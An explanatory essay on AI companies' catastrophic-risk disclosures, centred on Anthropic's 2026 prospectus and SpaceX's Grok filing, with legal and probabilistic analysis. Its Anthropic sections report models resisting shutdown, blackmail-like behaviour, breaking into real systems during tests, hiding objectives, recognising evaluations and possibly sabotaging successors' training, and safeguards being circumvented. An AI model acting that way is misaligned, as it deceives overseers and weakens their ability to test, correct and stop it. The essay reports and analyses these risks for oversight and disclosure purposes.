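# How AI Companies Disclose Catastrophic Risks to Investors and Regulators

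## What a risk disclosure is and how to judge one

A risk disclosure is a written statement in which a company tells outsiders what could go wrong with its business or products. Most cover ordinary problems, such as a lawsuit or a cheaper competitor. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), also describe catastrophic risks. These are ways a model could contribute to mass death or extreme economic damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The companies describe these risks in several kinds of document, written for different readers and under different rules, and a statement that satisfies one set of rules can be nearly useless to other readers.

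### Who receives what

Companies disclose risks to investors in securities filings. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must by law file a prospectus, on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must then file annual and quarterly reports. These filings must include risk factors, which are passages describing what could harm the investment. The company can be liable for misleading statements in them.

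Regulators receive documents that the public mostly never sees. SB 53, a 2025 California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its strictest requirements on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents. The law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law. In Europe, companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a Model Report on each covered model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Companies must comply with the AI Act, on which the code is based, whether or not they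 sign.

AI companies inform the public through safety frameworks, which are policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and system cards, which describe the tests, risks and safeguards of one model. Some companies also publish a risk report that covers all their models together. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, for each new model, a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. It does not require them to publish a risk report.

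OpenAI now keeps two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, while the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy on the most serious risks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to publish an explanation of whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

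### What American securities law requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's code for what filings must contain, covers risk factors. According to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the "material factors" that make the investment speculative or risky, give each one a subcaption that adequately describes it, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its securities. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that lists them anyway must put them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages near the front. The discussion must also be in plain English, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, includes using "definite, concrete, everyday words".

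The SEC has wanted short risk sections for about sixty years. Its first guidance, in 1964, called for brief paragraphs on what made an offering speculative, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. A formal rule followed in 1982, and in 2005 the SEC extended it to annual and quarterly reports. Paul Atkins, who was a commissioner then and now chairs the SEC, recalled in February 2026 that regulators had expected "two or three pages", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). The SEC tried again with *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which aimed to discourage repetition and immaterial information. That reform added the word "material", which the National Law Review explains as a way to limit companies to the risks that reasonable investors would consider important.

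The earlier rule change does not seem to have made risk factor sections shorter. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 pages of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, compared with 38 pages in its rival SpaceX's filing. The rules may change again. Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited public comment on revising the regulation until April 13, 2026, and JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* mentions the idea of a standard set of baseline risks. If companies no longer had to write those out, the specific dangers might be easier to find.

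The key term in judging a risk disclosure is "material". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when making a decision. For events that may never happen, the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger, and then it merged. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the share price down. The Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on how probable the deal is and how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarizes this test as probability multiplied by magnitude.

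The same arithmetic works for a catastrophe. If a company worth $1.75 trillion faces a 0.1% chance each year of an AI disaster that destroys its entire value, the expected loss is 0.001 × $1.75 trillion, or $1.75 billion a year. Even at one chance in a hundred thousand, it would be $17.5 million. So a low probability alone does not justify omitting the risk, although the Court set no numerical cut-off and a judge could still find a very small risk immaterial. But an investor cannot calculate the expected loss without a probability, and Item 105 does not require the company to provide one.

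The sum also leaves out most of the harm. A share cannot fall below zero, so to a shareholder an accident that bankrupts the company and an accident that kills everyone on Earth have the same magnitude, $1.75 trillion. Under Item 105, companies describe how a risk could affect the company itself. Ortutay reports that when Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, it listed safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, and concluded that these "could adversely affect our business". This satisfies the rule but is of little help to a regulator, or to anyone else who wants to know how many people outside the company could get hurt.

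### Where a catastrophe begins

Documents written for regulators and the public do cover harm to other people, but their thresholds differ. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, and lawmakers halved it to 50 before passing the bill.

| Text | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
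| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* ("severe harm") | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |

The thresholds in the last two rows are far apart. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand and "hundreds of billions" only two hundred billion, OpenAI's threshold is about forty times higher than California's for people harmed and two hundred times higher for financial damage. A cyberattack that did $20 billion in damage could be catastrophic under California's definition and fall well short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion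 to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. Still, a sentence such as "we consider the risk of catastrophe low" can be true under one definition and false under the other, so readers need to know which one the company is using.

Besides the numbers, California's definition limits how the harm can happen. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, it must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. It probably also excludes damage that builds up gradually. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2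 million each would total $2 billion, but they would be hard to count as a single incident.

### Four tests and three sentences

Since the law sets so few standards for the quality of a disclosure, readers need their own. Four tests are usually enough. A disclosure is concrete if it identifies which system could cause which harm, by what path and under what conditions. It is quantified if it gives a probability, a frequency, a size of harm or a measured test result. It is falsifiable if later events or an outside check could show it to be wrong. It is boilerplate if it is so general that many companies could use it unchanged. In practice, a disclosure can do well on one test and badly on another, as three real sentences show.

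Anthropic gave investors a bare warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes from the prospectus. On its own, the warning doesn't identify a system, explain how the harm would happen, or include a number. No outcome could prove it wrong, because "could" is compatible with both disaster and its absence. The warning is boilerplate among developers of advanced AI, since any of them could print it unchanged. It is not generic in the sense of Item 105, which is about risks that fit any company, because a supermarket chain could not print it.

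A conditional commitment does better. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and develop ways to exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The commitment is concrete because it specifies an ability, a condition and a consequence. It is barely quantified, since it gives no number for "many". It is falsifiable only once a model meets the condition, and for a long time none did. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, so outsiders could start checking whether the company kept its commitment.

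The promise still has weak points. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it can do by itself, on paper. It can also change the policy, and two weeks before the Astra announcement it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A promise can also take the same form but commit the company to much less. In its other framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The company decides what is acceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

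The third sentence is a stated probability. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills off humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, who mentions no time frame. Unlike most risk factors, both estimates are quantified and neither is boilerplate, but neither is concrete about how the catastrophe would happen. Hubinger's estimate is hardly falsifiable, even though it has a deadline. Someone who believed in a 10% risk would already expect humanity to survive the decade with a probability of about 90%, so survival would be little evidence against the estimate, and if humanity died out, no one would be left to check it.

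### Why quiet years prove little

Some arithmetic shows how bad the problem is. A 10% risk over a decade, spread evenly, comes to roughly 1% a year. Compare someone who believes in 1% a year with someone who believes in 0.1%, and suppose that ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of ten quiet years is:

- at 0.1% a year: (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 0.990
- at 1% a year: (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 0.904

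Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.09, so ten quiet years favour the lower estimate only slightly. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely would end up about 52% confident in the lower one. It would take about 330 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Pooling companies' records helps a little. If ten developers had equal and independent risks, a decade without a catastrophe would provide a hundred company-years of evidence and favour the lower estimate by about 2.5 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence because models will change between 2026 and 2036, and a year without a catastrophe from an old model is weak evidence about a new one. A catastrophe would be more informative, since it is ten times as likely in any given year under the higher estimate.

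A useful disclosure therefore needs claims that someone can test sooner, about things that happen often or that a tester can stage. OpenAI made such a claim in August 2026. Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring of models in training aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, using about 20% extra computing. This is only a target, but a small change would make it easier to test. Suppose the company claimed that the monitor catches 99% of such cases in time, and a sceptic thought the true figure was 90%. An outside tester stages fifty cases, and the monitor catches them all in time. That result has a probability of about 0.605 if the company is right and about 0.005 if the sceptic is right, a ratio of roughly 117 to 1. The test might take only a few days.

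Such a test measures only how well the monitor works. Inferring from it that a catastrophe is less likely requires judgement, including about whether the staged cases resemble what a more capable model would do. Tests of the models themselves have a similar limit. OpenAI treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound on its abilities in real use, so a test that finds a dangerous ability is more conclusive than one that finds none.

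## Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026

Investors knew much of what was in Anthropic's prospectus before the company filed it on October 26, 2026. In June, Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. In late September, Reuters reviewed a version and reported its warnings about threats to humanity's existence in a story carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add third-quarter results, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

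The prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, beginning on page 26. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than four and a half hours. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that neither the SEC nor any other regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. It therefore helps to separate what Anthropic states as fact, which someone could check, from what it says "could" happen.

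### Extinction, with and without numbers

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence in which Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers lacked proper safeguards, particularly if someone misused, copied or weaponised the systems or let them run with a high degree of autonomy.

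In that sentence, Anthropic states as fact only that people have raised concerns. This is easy to check and would be true even if the concerns were baseless. Anthropic does not say there whether it shares them, and it refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in general, whoever builds them.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes the warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives". Semafor's journalists imagined how lawyers would put this in a prospectus, writing a mock risk factor that offered no guarantee that "the company's products" would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. The mock version was more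 direct than the sentence Anthropic eventually filed, which was not about the company's own products.

Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger then estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The same newsletter reports that he considered current models low-risk. The two views are compatible if the danger grows as models improve. For example, a risk of 0.1% in the first year that grew by half every year would reach nearly 4% in the tenth year and total about 11% over the decade. An investor could therefore accept every reassurance about today's models and still face most of the risk, because a share is a claim on profits many years ahead.

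None of the risk passages that the Associated Press, Fortune, Axios and ABC News quoted from the prospectus gives a probability for a catastrophe. Anthropic has described likelihoods elsewhere, but in words rather than numbers. For example, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

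| Who | What might happen | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | AI destroys humanity | 10% to 25% | no date reported |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher | AI kills off humanity | more than 10% | within a decade |
| Anthropic, prospectus | advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks | "could" | no date |
| Anthropic, *Risk Report* | the models covered have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed | "very unlikely" | at the time of the report |

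These statements do not contradict each other, because the two percentages are personal opinions about AI from all developers, while the *Risk Report* covers particular Anthropic models. The best reason for leaving the percentages out of the prospectus is that no accepted method produces them and they are not estimates of what Anthropic itself will do. Anthropic may also have wanted to limit its legal risk. It warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, and a specific percentage would be easier to use that way than a statement that harm "could" occur.

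Still, investors would probably want to know the chief executive's estimate. If Anthropic's market value is $1.75 trillion, a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $175 billion, more than five times the $33.24 billion in revenue that the company reported for the first nine months of 2026. The estimate was public, but Anthropic did not include it in the prospectus, the document meant to inform investors.

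### Models that act alone and build their successors

Anthropic also warned that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and gave three possible causes: misalignment, mistakes in specifying the system's objective, and self-preserving behaviour. The warning does not identify a system or a harm, so on its own it is hardly more concrete than the one about humanity.

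Mills reports that, according to Anthropic, AI models including its own have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests, although it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. These statements are more useful than warnings about what "could" happen because they could turn out to be false or incomplete. The blackmail statement still lacks a frequency, so readers cannot tell whether a model attempts blackmail in one staged test out of ten or one in a million, which would make it a very different product.

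The most concrete warning concerns how Anthropic builds its models. According to Nolan, the company told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It warned that a misaligned model might undermine that work, introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or interfere with the training of later models.

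*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's related warning on page 28 that a flaw could pass from one model to the next, "compounding across successive versions". For example, a model with a hidden flaw could help write its successor's training code or check the successor's behaviour. If the flaw affected that work and reviewers missed the problem, the successor could inherit the flaw and pass it on when it helped build another model. Suppose each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that was never found or removed. The tenth model would then have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of carrying at least one such flaw.

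The 5% is invented, and Anthropic offered no figure of its own. It also did not quantify the "large and growing share", although a company can measure how much of its code its models write. Anthropic could have given a single percentage, which investors could have tracked from quarter to quarter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning that models do more and more of the work of making better models. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Carpenter quotes the company's warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". If so, a plan to add safeguards once progress speeds up could start too late.

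### Tests that models can recognise

Many of Anthropic's assurances depend on tests of how its models behave, and the company told investors that such tests may be getting less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic said models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment (how well a model's aims match its developers' intentions) "may decline as a result". In the September draft, Anthropic called models' potential awareness of testing "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some abilities might stay hidden until they caused a serious incident after release.

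If a misaligned model can recognise tests, passing them may be weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a well-aligned model always passes a test, and a misaligned model fails 90% of the tests it mistakes for real situations. If the misaligned model never recognises a test, a pass is ten times as likely from the well-aligned model, so passing is good evidence of alignment. Now suppose the misaligned model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It then fails only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of tests and passes the other 82%. A pass is now only about 1.2 times as likely from the well-aligned model, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

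The warning that the models can recognise tests is probably the most important, although it sounds less dramatic than the one about humanity. It is partly a statement of fact, which outside testers could check if Anthropic gave them enough access. It contains no estimate of how often the models recognise tests, which readers need to decide how far to discount good results. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be "more prevalent than we believe".

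Mills reports a warning that models could work faster than human reviewers can monitor them. Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, but told investors that its success depends largely on building the best models. In the draft, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The risk of inadequate safeguards is therefore hard to treat as bad luck, because Anthropic sets the pace of its own releases, even if competitors push it to go faster.

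In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not disclose what it spent, though it could easily have included a number. Earlier in September, according to The Straits Times, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and computing power is only part of the cost. But if Anthropic disclosed the same figure every quarter, investors could see whether safety work was keeping up with the rest of its research.

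### Weapons, cyberattacks and insurance

Anthropic wrote that criminals "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, according to Nolan, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. ABC News quotes the company's statement that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic expects future models to demonstrate them too. It also acknowledged that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

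This disclosure does fairly well on the tests. It identifies a group of models, a type of harm and a path to it, and an independent laboratory could check whether the models have the abilities in question. Its weak point is the phrase "meaningful assistance", which could cover anything from saving a trained chemist an afternoon to helping a novice through steps they could not complete alone. Anthropic also did not say how often people get past its safeguards. According to Ortutay, the company disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to a biological weapon. A count of blocked attempts would not show how many others had succeeded, but testers could estimate how often attempts succeed by staging their own.

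Anthropic warned that the cost of a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The warning implies a very large loss but gives no figure. AI companies' difficulty in getting enough insurance was already known. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims instead. Those claims concerned matters such as copyright, so they were far smaller than the catastrophic losses in the prospectus.

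Insurers lack reliable data on past AI losses, as EconoFact explains, but they can still estimate losses from events that have never happened. An AI Frontiers essay proposes an exercise for AI similar to one in the US government's terrorism insurance programme (TRIP), which asks insurers to estimate the total losses from imaginary disasters, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms. Anthropic could have done something like this in its prospectus by describing one scenario, estimating the damage and comparing it with the cover it holds. Even a rough estimate would have been more informative to investors than a warning that the losses might be too big for the insurance industry.

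### Criticisms of the filing

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

In Anthropic's defence, few companies tell investors that their products have shown behaviour resembling blackmail or could help people develop weapons. Mills calls the paperwork "unusually candid". A company must also be able to support what it writes in a prospectus, and no one can prove that extinction has a particular probability. But this does not explain why the sentence about humanity doesn't say who raised the concerns. Anthropic could have supported "Our chief executive has put the chance at 10% to 25%"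 just as easily as "Concerns have been raised", and investors would have learned much more. Mowshowitz is right about that sentence, though his criticism fits the passages on testing and misuse less well.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus presents catastrophes, rogue agents and job losses only as risks to Anthropic. He proposes that the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. He reports that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. The proposed statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

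One could reply that a prospectus exists to inform investors and that Item 105 requires nothing more. Anthropic also publishes other documents about harm to the public, including the *Risk Report*. And some entries in Chakravorti's register would be odd for Anthropic to account for, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

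However, his proposal has a stronger legal basis than this reply suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it states on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law already requires such a corporation to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. Adding measured results to a report the company must already write would be a modest change, and the results would be most useful if someone outside the company checked them.

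Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, argued that Anthropic should resolve safety concerns before listing its shares. One argument for this order is that a company has a reason to accept conditions while it is trying to raise money, but loses much of that reason once it has the money. Mills also points out that pressure from public investors to beat competitors could conflict with the company's safety commitments.

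No one has defined when safety concerns would count as resolved, and Anthropic says some of them may become harder to assess. A specific condition, such as passing an outside test of the company's monitoring, would be a stronger demand than asking it to resolve its safety concerns in general. Staying private would not have stopped Anthropic from building models, though it would have spared the company from publishing a prospectus and regular financial reports. Public shareholders will have limited power to use their votes to push the company to move faster. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by this protection because, by his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

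### Why shareholders have less to lose than everyone else

The dispute over whose losses count would matter less if Anthropic's owners had to pay for all the harm it caused. But under limited liability, shareholders are not personally responsible for a company's debts. Someone who bought 100 shares at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $8,300, even if a court orders Anthropic to pay trillions to the victims of a disaster.

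If an accident caused $1 trillion in damage, Anthropic would pay what it could and then go bankrupt. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, reports that the company held $112 billion in cash and equivalents and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. That $131 billion would cover about 13% of the damage. Anthropic has raised more money since and could sell other assets, but its shares and technology would probably be worth far less after such an accident. The victims would bear the remaining losses unless insurers or taxpayers covered them.

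This affects decisions long before anyone sues. Suppose Anthropic has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a safeguard costing $5 billion a year would remove that risk.

- Expected loss to society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year
- Expected loss to shareholders: at most 0.001 × $1.75 trillion = $1.75 billion a year

The safeguard saves society twice what it costs. But it would cost shareholders $5 billion and spare them an expected loss of only $1.75 billion, so they would reject it if they cared only about the value of their shares. The gap between the benefit to society and the benefit to shareholders grows with the size of the disaster.

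Insurance can narrow such gaps. In LawAI's example of fire insurance, making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner does not gain from their protection and so has too little reason to pay for it. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains whenever a fire does not spread. An insurer liable for most of the damage from AI would likewise have a reason to demand safeguards. This works only for smaller accidents if the insurance industry lacks the capacity to cover larger ones, as Anthropic says it may. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. That would help to compensate victims, but without conditions it would give AI companies no new reason to be careful.

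Two things make the problem less severe than the arithmetic suggests. Many shares belong to people who also own funds invested across the whole economy, and a $10 trillion disaster would hurt those investments too. Such investors might want the safeguard, but they could hardly insist on it because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's directors also have a duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of other people, which permits them to buy safeguards that do not pay for themselves. But the duty does not specify how much weight to give a life or a trillion dollars of damage, so much depends on what the directors think is reasonable.

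### How the shares sold

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. On November 19, the first day of trading, the price rose 17%, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), but by December 4 it was around $120, about 45% above the offer price.

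The share price cannot show that investors disbelieved the warnings about human extinction. Reuters had reported the existential warning nearly a month before the public filing, and Amodei and Hubinger had already given their estimates. Kedrosky points out that most of what drew attention in the filing had leaked weeks earlier, and that markets respond to differences from what people expect. The warnings also stayed the same while the price fell below $83 and then climbed to $120, so they are unlikely to explain either movement.

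Even a complete surprise might have had little effect, because extinction would make every other investment worthless as well. Let p be the probability that AI kills everyone, and suppose that if humanity survives, $100 invested in Anthropic will be worth A and $100 in government bonds will be worth B. The expected values are:

- Anthropic: (1 − p) × A
- bonds: (1 − p) × B

The ratio between them is A/B, whatever p is. An investor who raised their estimate of p from 0% to 25% would expect less from both investments but would have no financial reason to switch from one to the other. They might save less and spend more now, and if enough people did so, asset prices in general could fall. An observer could not detect that economy-wide change from Anthropic's share price alone.

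A smaller catastrophe that ruined Anthropic but left the rest of the economy standing would make its shares worthless while the bonds kept their value, so fear of such an accident should lower the share price. But the price also depends on investors' other expectations. An investor who thinks the shares will be worth $150 if all goes well, and sees a 20% chance that an accident will wipe them out, values them at 0.8 × $150 = $120. Another who sees no danger but expects slower growth might also arrive at $120. The price on December 4 would have been the same whichever of these views buyers held.

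## Other AI companies' filings and the evidence on boilerplate

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, filed a prospectus on May 20, 2026, five months before Anthropic did, and amended it soon afterwards. In February it had bought the AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. Item 105 applied to both SpaceX and Anthropic, but they described very different dangers.

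### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX was most specific about harm that had already brought it lawsuits. In its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), the company named two features that produce blunter or more irreverent output, an image mode called "Spicy" and a voice mode called "Unhinged". It warned that they carry "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

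Some of this had already happened. SpaceX reported that authorities in the United States and elsewhere were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent, or content showing children in sexualised contexts. Plaintiffs had sued over the same allegations. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether SpaceX's AI business complied with European privacy law, including in how it handled children's data. The company also disclosed that it had already lost access to certain markets because of regulatory action, but it did not name the markets.

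Swift (2026) called the disclosures about Grok's legal risks "unvarnished" in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, an article for the legal news service MLex. The disclosures do well on most of the four tests. They identify a product, a harm and the people it affects, and courts and regulators will eventually decide whether the allegations are true. There is also a dollar figure, as SpaceX reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

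Accounting rules probably require that number. An American company must set money aside once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. Lawsuits over existing images can meet these conditions. The rule usually doesn't require a figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the loss is neither probable nor possible to estimate reasonably.

SpaceX was much vaguer about other kinds of misuse. It acknowledged that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI for improper purposes, including copyright infringement, cyberattacks and "activities that threaten people's safety". It gave no examples, count or estimate of the damage, so an investor cannot tell whether the threat to safety was bad medical advice or an attack on a hospital. The company added that it may have no insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its technology.

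A few of SpaceX's phrases come closer to the dangers Anthropic described. SpaceX mentioned "issues related to AI agents", which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It warned that hackers could compromise its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief could use them to run a copy of the model. SpaceX also included "AI deception" between sycophancy and consumer protection in a long list of topics that expose it to risk, but didn't explain what it meant by the term.

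In the risk factors about its business, SpaceX described California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and a similar New York law as rules that could raise its costs or delay its products. In those risk factors, it did not mention biological weapons, a model that escapes its developer's control, or AI causing human extinction, and it did not tell investors whether Grok could contribute to the kind of catastrophe these laws are meant to prevent.

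### Disasters that SpaceX did describe

SpaceX is generally willing to discuss disasters. It warned that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated land as they return from space, and that a failure could involve "structural breakup, loss of control, or debris dispersal" and kill people. It reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had classed several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, as mishaps. Starship could fly again only after the agency determined that the problem did not affect public safety.

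SpaceX also described a catastrophe in orbit that has never happened. It said a cyberattack could disable many of its satellites and set off "a cascading collision event", leaving its own orbits and perhaps others unusable for an extended period. It gave no probability, but it identified a trigger, the steps that would follow, and a harm that would reach other satellite operators. The lack of a precedent therefore cannot explain why it wrote nothing similar about Grok.

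SpaceX mentioned extinction elsewhere in the prospectus, as a reason to settle other planets. It argued that living on a single planet exposes humanity to "existential threats that are unpredictable and uncontrollable", and said it did not want people to share the fate of the dinosaurs. Musk will receive a billion of his shares only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Since the prospectus covers extinction and a Mars colony, it could also have included a paragraph on what a much more capable Grok might do.

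One plausible explanation is that the FAA investigates rocket failures and can ground a vehicle, which gives the company's lawyers specific events to report and a specific way for an accident to cost money. With Grok, regulators were asking about privacy, children and explicit images, and SpaceX was most specific about those subjects. If companies mostly disclose what regulators and plaintiffs already ask about, their risk factors will tend to omit dangers that neither group has asked about yet.

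### Whether AI is too small a part of SpaceX to matter

SpaceX could argue that even a serious AI accident would matter less to its shareholders than to Anthropic's, because AI is a sideline for SpaceX. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the business. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives the AI unit's revenue, including X's, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) gives the size of the markets SpaceX hopes to enter. The other figures come from the amended prospectus.

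| Measure | AI | Whole company | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $818 million | $4,694 million | 17% |
| Capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $7,723 million | $10,107 million | 76% |
| Potential market, by SpaceX's estimate | $26.5 trillion | $28.5 trillion | 93% |

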